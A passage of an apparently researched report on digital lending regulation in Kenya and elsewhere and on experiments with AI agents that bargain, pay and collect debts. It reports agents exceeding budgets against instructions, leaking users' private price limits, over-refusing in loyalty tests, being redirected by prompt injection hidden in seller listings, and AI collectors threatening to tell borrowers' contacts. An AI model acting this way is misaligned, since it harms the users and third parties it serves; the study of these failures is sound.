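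People who avoid borrowing because they fear this treatment are missing too. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Digital Interventions to Address Post-Contract Harassment and Over-Indebtedness Fears Among Women Entrepreneurs* describes an evaluation in Kenya of ways to address such fears and increase women's use of bank loans.

The average results are still good evidence against the claim that small digital loans generally make people poorer, and banning the loans would take away something that most borrowers in these studies valued. In Malawi, 90% of surveyed borrowers liked Kutchova and 12% had ever regretted a loan. In Nigeria, 94% of surveyed borrowers said they didn't regret borrowing from the lender.

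The welfare studies compare having a loan with having none, so an average benefit doesn't justify everything the lender does. A Kutchova borrower could be better off than she would be without credit and still have lost 125 kwacha to a fee she had no way of knowing about. To judge that hidden fee, researchers would have to compare her loan with the same loan with the fee disclosed. The Mexican study made this kind of comparison for speed, because all its borrowers received loans and only the wait differed. A similar test of debt shaming would be unethical, since a lender would have to harass people chosen at random. A ban could provide the comparison instead, if regulators enforced it from a known date and someone surveyed borrowers and their contacts before and after.

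## What regulators and app stores did, and what changed

Kenya banned debt shaming in April 2022, and a year later Google told loan apps to stop reading borrowers' contact lists. By 2025 the share of Kenyan loan apps asking for contacts seems to have fallen sharply. It is less clear whether lenders harass fewer people, because none of the surveys described earlier gives comparable figures from before and after the bans. Kenya's law also did not cover loans that banks make with phone companies, which made up most of the market.

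### What Kenya's 2022 regulations ban

Until the end of 2021, the Central Bank of Kenya had no authority over lenders that didn't take deposits, so a company could run a loan app without a licence. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*, by Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, traces how this changed, using 31 interviews with lenders, regulators and other experts. Reports of heavy debts and a borrower's widely publicised suicide in 2020 put pressure on the central bank. In December 2021 the president signed the Central Bank of Kenya (Amendment) Act, which required non-bank digital lenders to get a licence. An early version would also have made them hold a minimum amount of capital, as banks must, but Parliament dropped this requirement after the lenders' association objected.

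The detailed rules are in *The Central Bank of Kenya (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations* (Kenya Law, 2022), which took effect on 22 April 2022. When collecting debts, lenders may not use threats to harm a borrower's reputation or property, post her details online to shame her, or make unsolicited calls to her contacts. The bans cover conduct against "a customer or any other person", so they also protect relatives and employers. iPesa's text message threatening to contact 50 people about John Bigingi's debt would have broken several of these bans.

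The rules on data are looser. A lender may collect only the information it reasonably needs to assess, approve, pay out and collect a loan, but it could argue that it needs the borrower's contacts for this. The regulations ban lenders from opening the contact list only if they do so to message those people about a late payment, so some of the 13 approved Kenyan apps that failed the permissions audit may not have broken the regulations.

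The regulations set no maximum rate, but they require the lender to show the borrower every charge, the total cost and the annual percentage rate before lending. Once a loan is overdue, the lender can recover no more than the principal still owed, an equal amount of interest and reasonable collection costs. If the market trader borrows KSh 5,000 and repays nothing, her debt stops growing at KSh 10,000 plus those costs. At 15% a month, simple interest would take almost seven months to reach that limit, so the cap protects people with old debts but does little for someone who pays a month late.

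Lenders also can't report a debt of KSh 1,000 or less to a credit reference bureau. According to the lenders' association chair, bureaus had blacklisted many Kenyans for debts of under KSh 500.

The central bank can fine a lender up to KSh 500,000 (about $3,800) for a violation, plus KSh 10,000 for each day it continues. Such a fine is small for a company with a large loan book, but the central bank may penalise every violation separately. If it counted each of 50 harassed contacts as a violation, the maximum would be KSh 25 million. The central bank can also suspend or revoke the lender's licence, which is a much more serious threat.

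### The 2024 amendment and the new regulations

The Business Laws (Amendment) Act 2024 renamed digital credit providers "non-deposit-taking credit providers", so the law now clearly covers firms that lend from an office. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the industry and the public had been confused about who the rules covered. *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*, a guide by the law firm Spencer West, adds that a lender can lose its licence for unjustifiable charges or for failing to resolve a complaint properly and on time.

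Afriwise's *The Draft Central Bank of Kenya (Non-Deposit Taking Credit Providers) Regulations, 2025* reports that the central bank published draft regulations on 7 August 2025 to carry out the amendment. The draft (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025) would extend the collection bans to outside debt collectors and prohibit calls at "odd hours". The central bank could order lenders to refund charges they hadn't disclosed in the loan agreement. Lenders would also have to give applicants reasons as soon as they refused a loan, something the lenders' association chair has asked for. Firms with no more than KSh 20 million in capital would register through a simpler process instead of applying for a full licence.

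The final version, the 2026 regulations, is probably in force. Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* described the regulations as "freshly published" on 3 October 2026, and Kenyan regulations normally take effect on publication unless they name a later date. Parliament can still annul them. According to the impact statement, dated May 2026, the 2022 regulations will "stand revoked" once the new ones are published. The final text adds a fine of KSh 1 million for paying the annual licence fee late, which was not in the draft, so the draft's protections for borrowers may have changed too.

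The published rules also require lenders to apply a repayment first to principal, then to fees and finally to interest, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*. Suppose the trader owes KSh 5,000 in principal and KSh 750 in fees and interest, and pays KSh 5,000. If the lender took its charges first, she would still owe KSh 750 of principal, on which it could charge more interest. Under the new rule, she owes only the KSh 750 in charges. Analysts told the newspaper that the rule was unclear. It would make little difference on a loan with a single flat fee.

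The impact statement is almost no help in predicting what the regulations will do. Its cost-benefit analysis says they will affect only banks that break banking law and "will not impact the Public", but that passage appears to come from a statement about different regulations. The document also says there will be no additional regulatory cost, while Business Daily reports steep increases in compliance fees. The statement doesn't estimate how many borrowers lenders harass or overcharge, or how far the new rules would reduce that number.

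### How slowly licences came

The central bank announced its first ten licences in September 2022, by which time 288 lenders had applied. The later figures in the table come from Upadhyaya and colleagues, TechTrendsKE's *CBK Adds 32 Digital Lenders* (2026), Kipkemoi's *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (2026), and Capital FM.

| Date | Lenders licensed | Applications since March 2022 | Share licensed |
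|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 10 | 288 | 3% |
| March 2024 | 51 | 480 | 11% |
| April 2026 | 227 | More than 800 | Under 29% |
| July 2026 | 252 | More than 800 | Under 32% |
| October 2026 | 281 | More than 900 | Under 32% |

The central bank granted about two licences a month between September 2022 and March 2024. It had licensed 195 lenders by December 2025, and it granted almost nine licences a month over the next ten months. Even at that pace, it would need almost six years to clear the more than 600 applications that haven't led to a licence, though some of the applicants have probably given up.

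The central bank says many applicants haven't sent all their documents. The 2022 regulations give it 60 days to license a suitable applicant, starting when the application is complete. People interviewed by Upadhyaya and colleagues gave other explanations, which could be true as well: the central bank's small supervision team, its demanding checks on owners and directors, and a definition of digital credit so broad that it covered many extra firms.

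Firms that were already lending in April 2022 had six months to apply, and those that did could keep lending until the central bank decided. The conduct rules applied to them in the meantime. But a borrower in March 2024 who wanted to avoid unlicensed lenders would have had to rule out almost nine in ten applicants, including firms that were following the rules while they waited.

The public register is also hard for borrowers to use. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) still lists companies, not apps, so borrowers need to know which company owns an app before they can look it up. The 2025 draft would require lenders to tell the central bank which apps they use, so it could add the names to the directory.

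Licensing seems to have changed which firms lend. Upadhyaya and colleagues report, based on a single interviewee, that several lenders left the market, including some known for especially bad data practices. Another lender bought a stake in a microfinance bank, which let it avoid waiting for a licence and put it under different rules.

The market kept growing. Licensed lenders had 9.6 million loans worth KSh 165.1 billion in August 2026, about 10% more by value than in May. Some of this growth may come from firms that were already lending but entered the figures only when they got a licence. The same may be true of the doubling in outstanding loans that The Rio Times reported for the year to June.

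None of these figures measures how lenders behave. The 2022 regulations require every lender to record its customers' complaints and how it resolved them. If the central bank collected those records and published the number of complaints per 10,000 loans, it would be easier to tell whether licensing had reduced abuse. But the records would still miss complaints from many relatives and employers, because they aren't customers.

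### Fines for misusing contacts

In April 2023 the office of Kenya's data protection commissioner fined the digital lender Whitepath KSh 5 million, the most the Data Protection Act allows. In September it fined Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash, KSh 2.975 million for using contact details from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls.

These penalties confirm that some lenders did what borrowers had described, but they were probably too small to deter others. A lender that earns a 15% fee on KSh 5,000 loans would recover Mulla Pride's fine from about 4,000 loans, ignoring its other costs. The most popular apps had over a million downloads.

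The commissioner later asked for two lenders to lose their licences, which would hurt a lender far more than a fine. Only the central bank can revoke a licence, so a lender has less to fear from misusing data if the two regulators don't act together.

Harassment didn't stop. In a phone survey that Spriggs and Kipkemboi published two years after the ban, 19% of Kenyan borrowers reported it. The rate may have been higher before, but no earlier survey included the same question.

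### The lenders that the law left out

Upadhyaya and colleagues mainly argue that the 2021 Act missed most of the market. The 2022 regulations don't apply to institutions licensed under the Banking Act, so they exclude M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa and Fuliza. Estimates from around 2019 put Safaricom and its partner banks' share of the market at over 80%. In the first half of 2022, when the regulations took effect, Fuliza alone lent about KSh 1.6 billion a day.

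The researchers attribute the exemption to what political scientists call structural power. A government tends to protect large companies' interests without being asked because it depends on them for tax, jobs and, in this case, the payment system most Kenyans use. The researchers found no evidence that Safaricom or the banks lobbied for the exemption, and Parliament rejected the few changes Safaricom proposed. Officials and newspapers blamed the problem on "rogue", often foreign, app lenders in a market they described as otherwise well run.

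A simpler explanation for the exemption is that the central bank already supervised banks but had no power over app lenders, so Parliament filled the gap. A lack of lobbying is equally consistent with this explanation and with structural power, and the interviews aren't enough to tell which is right.

The same point is the main defence of the exemption. Banks need a licence and face inspections. The central bank has fined a record 33 banks for breaking rules on loan rates, according to a September 2026 headline in Business Daily. Kenya's competition authority also requires banks and phone companies to show the cost of a transaction on the customer's phone before it goes through. Upadhyaya and colleagues accept that a small number of app lenders committed a disproportionate share of the worst privacy violations.

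This defence is convincing for debt shaming but weaker for prices. Bank supervision is mainly meant to keep banks solvent, and a bank can be solvent while its customers struggle to pay its fees. When Kenya capped bank interest rates in 2016, Safaricom and M-Shwari's bank successfully argued in court that the cap didn't apply because they charged fees, not interest. M-Shwari's annual rate of about 90% was half the 180% that Tala and Branch charged in 2021, but still very high for a loan from a supervised bank.

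Kutchova, a partnership between a phone company and a bank, charged borrowers in Malawi an undisclosed late fee. A Kenyan app lender that did the same would break the 2022 regulations, but because of the exemption, those regulations wouldn't cover a Kenyan loan from a similar partnership. Other banking or consumer law might still prohibit the fee.

The 2025 draft still exempts banks. It also exempts shops that offer credit only as part of selling their own goods. Rules that depend on the type of company can treat identical loans differently, and rules for AI agents could have the same problem.

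### Rules in four other countries

Other countries have chosen different combinations of limits on data, price and collection.

Nigeria's consumer protection commission replaced its interim rules with full regulations in July 2025. The regulations allow fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of a lender's turnover, and ban automatic loans to people who haven't requested them. Akanji and colleagues collected the apps for their audit that month, so the many Nigerian violations they found reflect conduct under the interim rules more than under the new ones. Those findings would be a useful baseline for a second audit.

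In May 2025 India's central bank issued new directions for banks and other regulated lenders, the kind of lender that Kenya's regulations exempt. Lenders must pay the loan directly into the borrower's bank account and let her cancel within a cooling-off period of at least one day by repaying the principal and a proportionate share of the cost. This gives her a night to reconsider, as the overnight delays at the Mexican lender did, but doesn't make her wait for the money. It helps only if she hasn't already spent the loan. India also requires platforms that offer loans from several lenders to show all the matching offers without favouring one, a rule that could matter for AI agents that search for loans.

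The Philippines bans collectors from contacting people in the borrower's contact list unless they are guarantors. For small short-term loans, it also caps total interest, fees and penalties at 100% of the amount borrowed, however long the borrower takes to repay. This cap is tighter than Kenya's, which allows collection costs on top. Still, almost half of the approved Philippine apps in the audit broke the country's data rules.

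Indonesia regulates prices more strictly than data, which lenders may collect with the user's consent. It caps the cost of consumer loans of up to six months at 0.3% a day, or 9% over 30 days. M-Shwari's 7.5% fee would be legal there, but the 15% to 22% a month charged by one Nigerian app would not. The audit didn't cover prices, so it doesn't show whether Indonesian lenders comply with the cap.

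### Google's ban as enforcement

Google's ban on loan apps' access to contacts applies in all these countries, and it is easier to check than a ban on harassment. To enforce Kenya's collection rules, a regulator has to find out that a lender called someone's employer, but Google can read an app's list of permissions before anyone installs it. A lender removed from the Play Store loses its main source of new customers.

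Google has also given Kenyan digital lenders a strong reason to apply for a licence. One person interviewed by Upadhyaya and colleagues said the Play Store now accepts only those that have applied. But an application shows little about how a lender treats its customers, and the central bank has taken years to decide on some applications.

The best evidence that lenders changed their behavior comes from the permissions their apps request. In July 2021, all eight common Kenyan loan apps that Munyendo and colleagues examined asked for access to contacts. Four years later, Akanji and colleagues audited 33 Kenyan apps, counting access to contacts as a breach of both Google's policy and Kenya's rules. Only nine apps breached both, so at most nine (27%) could still have been asking for contacts.

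This comparison doesn't prove that the ban caused the drop, because the two groups of apps differ. The 2021 apps were popular ones from before licensing began, while the 2025 apps all belonged to companies that had passed the central bank's checks. Some of the drop may come from lenders leaving the market, and Kenya's regulations could also have contributed. Comparing old and new versions of the same apps would help separate these causes.

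Google's enforcement was also incomplete. Two years after the ban, 43% of the approved apps in the five-country audit still broke Google's policy, often by asking for data other than contacts. Google removed the 93 apps only after the researchers reported them.

The ban can't recover contact lists lenders copied before 2023. It also doesn't cover loans people take out by dialling a short code, or numbers borrowers type in themselves. In those cases, borrowers and their families still depend on a regulator to act on complaints.

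## What experiments show about AI agents that buy and negotiate

Kenya's rules and Google's ban restrict lenders, but a borrower's own AI agent can also cost her money. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which language models buy things like cars, headphones and restaurant meals. The agents usually buy something, but they often take the first offer, pay nearly as much as the user is willing to, or reveal facts that weaken the user's position. The best evidence on real debts comes from a Chinese lender whose AI callers collected less than its human callers.

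### Bargaining over consumer goods

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents bargain over 50 products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the budget. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price, stay within the budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary.

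If a phone sells for $1,000 and costs the shop $700, the buyer's budget in the five versions of the test would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 or $560. The $560 budget is below the shop's cost, so the buyer's agent should walk away. Nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, all from 2025 or earlier, played both buyer and seller against each other and themselves.

Stronger models got better deals. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, got 3.0% from the same seller, about half as much. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from GPT-3.5, the discount rose to 17.4%. The reported loss from using a weak buyer, about 2% of the price, mostly reflects real estate because the average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million.

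The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. If bargaining over loans works the same way, borrowers would gain less from using a better agent than they would lose if the lender used one.

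Some buyer agents also broke their instructions by overspending. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven models in 0.4% to 4.8%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so only the users with the least money were at risk. If a Kenyan user's agent overspent, the payment might still go through, because Fuliza would cover the shortfall with an overdraft.

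Other buyers paid more than the retail price. This often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget early in the conversation. Many agents revealed it despite their instructions, and the seller then aimed for that figure. A lender could set its fee the same way if it learned the maximum a borrower could repay.

### Stronger models and better deals

Newer models still bargain badly. In 2026, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, each against a Gemini 3 Flash seller. It scored each deal by the share of the available gain that the buyer won. Suppose a lender would accept a fee of KSh 300 from the market trader, and she would pay up to KSh 750. A fee of KSh 300 would score 1, KSh 750 would score 0, and KSh 741 would score 0.02.

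Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but all four models scored at or near zero. In 95% of tasks, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. The other three models bargained diligently in roughly 90% of tasks and still got poor prices. Telling GPT-5.4 to work hard for its user raised its score by 0.12, which would save the trader KSh 54.

The seller's opening price was always above the buyer's limit. An agent that stopped bargaining as soon as the price became acceptable would therefore score close to zero, even though it had followed its instructions. Similarly, a limit on the fee might protect a borrower from the worst loans without getting her a good one.

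The most realistic bargaining experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend and couldn't intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In the real one, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model.

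For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so using the weaker model cost a user roughly 12% to 13% of that price. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The employees didn't notice the gap. They rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The deals in the mixed markets were never carried out, so people were judging them without having experienced the results. The cost of a weak agent is therefore hidden, like Kutchova's unpublished late fee, but unlike the fee it never appears on a bill.

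*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates supply-chain contracts, reports that stronger models create more value and are less likely to accept deals that leave them worse off. But an agent can create value without winning much of it for the user. Microsoft's buyer agents closed almost every deal and left nearly all the gain to the seller.

### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants or contractors, asked the businesses questions, received offers and paid. If a purchase met every requirement, the customer's benefit was its value minus its price. If it missed any requirement, the customer lost the whole price.

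Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the advantage was smaller in the least biased result, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1.

Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the others are no better. In the larger market, however, agents chose worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably worsened its result. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

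This resembles the haste of people who borrow through loan apps. If borrowers' agents chose among Kenya's licensed lenders this way, a lender would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its fee. But haste should be easier to correct in software than in a person under pressure, since an agent could wait for several offers before choosing, perhaps for only a few seconds.

Some businesses in the market also invented awards and reviews, falsely claimed that competitors caused food poisoning, or hid fake system instructions in their descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

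### Position, badges and sponsors

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed agents a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, then estimated how much each change affected the agent's choice.

These estimates show how much more a seller could charge without losing sales. If a badge adds b to a product's appeal, and p is the effect of the logarithm of price on that appeal, the possible price increase is exp(b/|p|) − 1. For Claude Sonnet 4, b is 1.060 for the "Overall Pick" badge and p is −1.623, so a seller with the badge could charge 92% more. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

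| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Unlike a rating, a product's position gave no indication of its quality, because the researchers had shuffled the products. Yet two of the three models would have paid about twice as much for a product in the top row, and telling them to ignore position barely helped. Even when the products were otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time.

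*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) explains that a platform could learn by trial and error that ranking the sellers that pay it most first raises its revenue, without knowing that the buyers' agents are biased. A loan comparison service could learn in the same way to put the lenders that pay higher commissions first. Even under India's rule against favouring one lender, one offer has to be listed first.

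Sellers can also influence agents with a single sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested agents on two equivalent products, adding a message such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one and raising its price until agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the product with the message at least 95% of the time in six versions of the test. But the price increase needed to offset the message ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the same held for loans, a lender using the strongest message could charge KSh 607 instead of KSh 500. The main model tested, GPT-4o, was already old. A true claim about popularity may also be useful information.

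The "Sponsored" label put agents off slightly, but a borrower has less protection when the company running her agent tells it to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction from the operator. The new study found that users could defend themselves by adding a simple request. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But a borrower who trusts the agent and needs money by evening may not think to add one.

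*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than search results did. When participants could swap their book for $1, the experiments found no significant evidence that chatbot users valued their books less than search users did. The chatbot changed what people chose without clearly leaving them worse off, but a bad loan can cost far more than an unwanted e-book.

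### Deceptive web pages

Agents that use ordinary websites also face dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) lists nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action among them. The loan apps that shut down when a user refused a permission used forced action.

*SusBench* (2025) inserts nine types of dark pattern into 55 real websites and gives agents 313 tasks. Its results suggest that agents differ in which patterns they fall for. *DECEPTICON* (2025) pairs manipulative pages with clean ones and ensures that an agent can avoid every trap.

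Failure rates depend heavily on test design. *Don't Click That* (2026) points out that an agent that goes straight to the right button may never encounter the deceptive part of a page, so tests that force agents to deal with that part produce more failures. Forced tests are probably too harsh for most shopping, but they may be closer to reality for loan apps, because a borrower often can't reach the application without passing the consent screen.

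### Giving away private facts

A borrower's agent needs to know how urgently she needs the money, but a lender could use the same fact to charge her more. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether agents protect such information when the other side asks for it or applies pressure. In one example, a woman wants $15,000 for her car but would accept as little as $12,000. She tells her agent not to reveal her lowest price or that she is keen to sell. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent gives it. The agent then accepts $11,500, which is below that price, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated".

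The researchers counted it as a failure when an agent revealed a fact, gave in to pressure, hinted that its user was desperate, or disclosed another person's confidential information. They also counted refusing a reasonable request from the agent's own user, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

Nine of the 13 models failed in less than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly by refusing reasonable requests. In new scenarios, the better group revealed a private fact in 18% of conversations and a private limit, such as a minimum price, in 9%. These averages include conversations in which the agent had explicit instructions to stay loyal to its user.

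Reducing leaks tended to increase refusals, and neither better instructions nor the extra training the researchers tried removed the trade-off. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. The scores also depend partly on language models acting as judges, although three of them gave the same verdicts on 60 clear-cut cases.

In these cases the borrower's own representative would give the information away in conversation, and no audit of permissions would detect it.

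Secrecy can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with different amounts of information about each other. In one negotiation, a Sonnet seller with very little information refused a price that would have earned it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so both got nothing. The experiment's safeguards also blocked 13 attempted trades, all in negotiations where the agents lacked full information. A lender and a borrower's agent that hide everything from each other could similarly miss a loan that suits both.

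### AI debt collectors

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI callers that collected debts for a large Chinese online lender. The debts became overdue between April 2021 and late 2022. The callers spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. They sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from scripts, which made them much less flexible than current AI agents.

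The lender usually left debts with no more than 300 yuan of principal (about $42) to AI callers permanently. Human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to compare debts just above and just below this cut-off. After a month, AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. After a year, the gap was still about 5 points.

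The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. AI callers handled half of the debts for the first few days before humans took over, while humans handled the other half throughout. The AI group was 12 points behind by the fifth day. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 and then barely changed for 11 months. Borrowers whom AI had called were one to two points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months.

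People talking to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than people talking to a human, and those who did promise were less likely to keep the promise. The researchers suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong. Human callers also phoned more often in the early days, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

The software pressured borrowers even though it collected less. It usually asked them to pay within two hours, and might suggest borrowing from family or friends. It could also mention telling their "emergency contacts" about the debt. These were usually parents and colleagues, who had no legal duty to repay. That is debt shaming, even though the borrower had supplied the names. If the software reached someone else who knew the borrower, it asked that person to pass on a message.

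A year after the missed payment, AI callers were still phoning borrowers almost twice a day. Human callers did not keep up their efforts nearly as long. When wages were taken into account, AI was less cost-effective than people on larger debts but matched them on small ones. Lenders therefore have the strongest reason to automate collection on small loans, which poorer borrowers often take.

Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which AI callers were as good as skilled human callers at persuading borrowers to renew a loan. The AI callers' success rate fell by 80% when they began by saying that they were AI.

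In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that newer language models conceded more than human negotiators, which may be more than lenders want. The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, then added planning and judging steps to improve the models' decisions. Borrowers can't rely on an AI collector staying lenient if the lender can change how it negotiates.

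### What simulations miss about people with little money

Research on AI financial advice is more relevant to households short of cash. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), about half of survey respondents said they used language models for personal finance. The study combined respondents' questions with simulations and found that the advice assumed people were unusually patient and did not fully keep spending steady after a loss of income. The advice also varied with users' gender, financial literacy and experience with AI, partly because people asked different questions and partly because models answered identical questions differently.

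This advice could fail poor users just after a shock like a lost job, when M-Shwari loans seemed to help. An adviser that overestimates the market trader's patience might tell her to save up for stock when she has nothing to sell tomorrow. But the study simulated the effects of following the advice rather than measuring what happened to poor people who took it.

The bargaining tests leave out most of what makes a small loan risky. Their buyers pay once and owe nothing afterwards, but the trader's loan could cause trouble a month later, when her rent is due. An agent that won her a lower fee but borrowed KSh 8,000 instead of KSh 5,000 might score well on these tests and still leave her unable to repay.

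In these simulations, a buyer who makes no deal usually scores zero, which also assumes that walking away is harmless. For a parent who can't buy medicine, getting no loan can be much worse than paying a high fee, but for someone with three overdue loans it may be the best result. A single score for bargaining skill doesn't show whether an agent's refusal helped or harmed the borrower.

Simulated users are also poor stand-ins for real ones, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* acknowledges. They never share a phone, struggle to read English or hide a debt from a spouse. Microsoft says its scenarios cover only English-language, American business settings. Anthropic's participants were real people, but they were volunteers at an AI company spending money it had given them. When an agent bought one of them a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, it did little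 harm.

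## AI agents already paying, lending and collecting

By late 2026, some Americans could have an AI agent buy things with their payment cards if they approved each purchase. Google, OpenAI and Visa had all published rules or guides for such payments. These schemes are for shopping, not borrowing, and most rely on cards, while the borrowers in this report mainly use mobile money. Several large US banks blocked outside agents from their customers' accounts or changed their terms to make customers responsible for what an agent does.

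### How an agent pays under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies who approves an agent's payment and who checks it. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked authorisations. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment provider, such as a bank or digital wallet, what the agent may pay.

Suppose the market trader wants her agent to buy flour this morning while she serves customers. The payment would work like this.

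1. The agent turns her request into limits, such as a maximum price and a list of approved shops.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model, shows her the limits, and she signs them. AP2 calls this an open mandate because it doesn't yet refer to a particular purchase.
3. The agent chooses the flour, and the shop sends it a signed record of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for exactly that purchase, using its own digital key.
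5. The payment provider compares the closed mandate with the limits and releases the payment details only if they match. The shop runs a similar check on the goods, takes the payment and issues a receipt.

If the trader is present when the agent is ready to buy, she sees the final goods and price and approves them herself.

The checks in step 5 also run on ordinary code, so an agent can't use persuasion to bypass them. In the bargaining simulations in the previous section, one model exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases. Under AP2, the payment provider should refuse such over-budget payments.

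A spending limit doesn't ensure that the user gets a good price, though. In the specification's illustrative example, an agent is allowed to spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and 13 seconds later it spends $199. That payment would pass every check even if the shop would have accepted $150.

AP2 gives the user some privacy. The shop receives the checkout mandate, while the spending limit is in the payment mandate, and the agent may reveal only the limits needed for each check. This is useful because sellers in the simulations often raised their price once they knew the buyer's budget. But the protocol doesn't control what the agent says while bargaining, so the agent could still reveal the budget.

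The weakest part of AP2 may be its proof that the user agreed, because the payment provider can accept either the user's signature or one from an approved agent company. In the published example, the key that signs the spending limits is labelled "agent-provider-key-1". If the trader denied agreeing to those limits, the evidence against her would come from the company whose agent she was complaining about.

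Even a genuine signature shows only that the user approved what was on the screen. The agent drafts the limits, and the user may approve them as quickly as borrowers approved loan apps' requests for access to their contacts.

### What a payment mandate can limit

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including the amount, total budget, payee, payment method, date, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. These limits would suit a loan repayment well. If the trader borrows KSh 5,000 at a 7.5% fee, she could authorise her agent to make only the payment below.

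| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Amount | No more than KSh 5,375 |
| Payee | The lender only |
| Date | The day the loan is due |
| Number of payments | One |
| Payment method | Her mobile-money account, if it supported AP2 |

A mandate like this could have helped some Kutchova borrowers in Malawi pay on time. It would also stop the agent from paying a late fee the trader hadn't agreed to, because the total would exceed the KSh 5,375 limit. But then the agent couldn't repay the debt either, and the lender might keep adding charges until the trader approved a higher limit.

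A payment mandate also covers only the money an agent pays out. It wouldn't by itself stop an agent from accepting a loan, which brings money in, or prevent automatic recovery of an overdue loan. AP2 lets developers define new limits, so they could add one on borrowing, but the payment limits in version 0.2 don't include one.

The draft also defines the maximum payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

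AP2 mandates apply to an agent's purchase only when both the business and the platform running the agent support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping.

### What OpenAI and the card networks have launched

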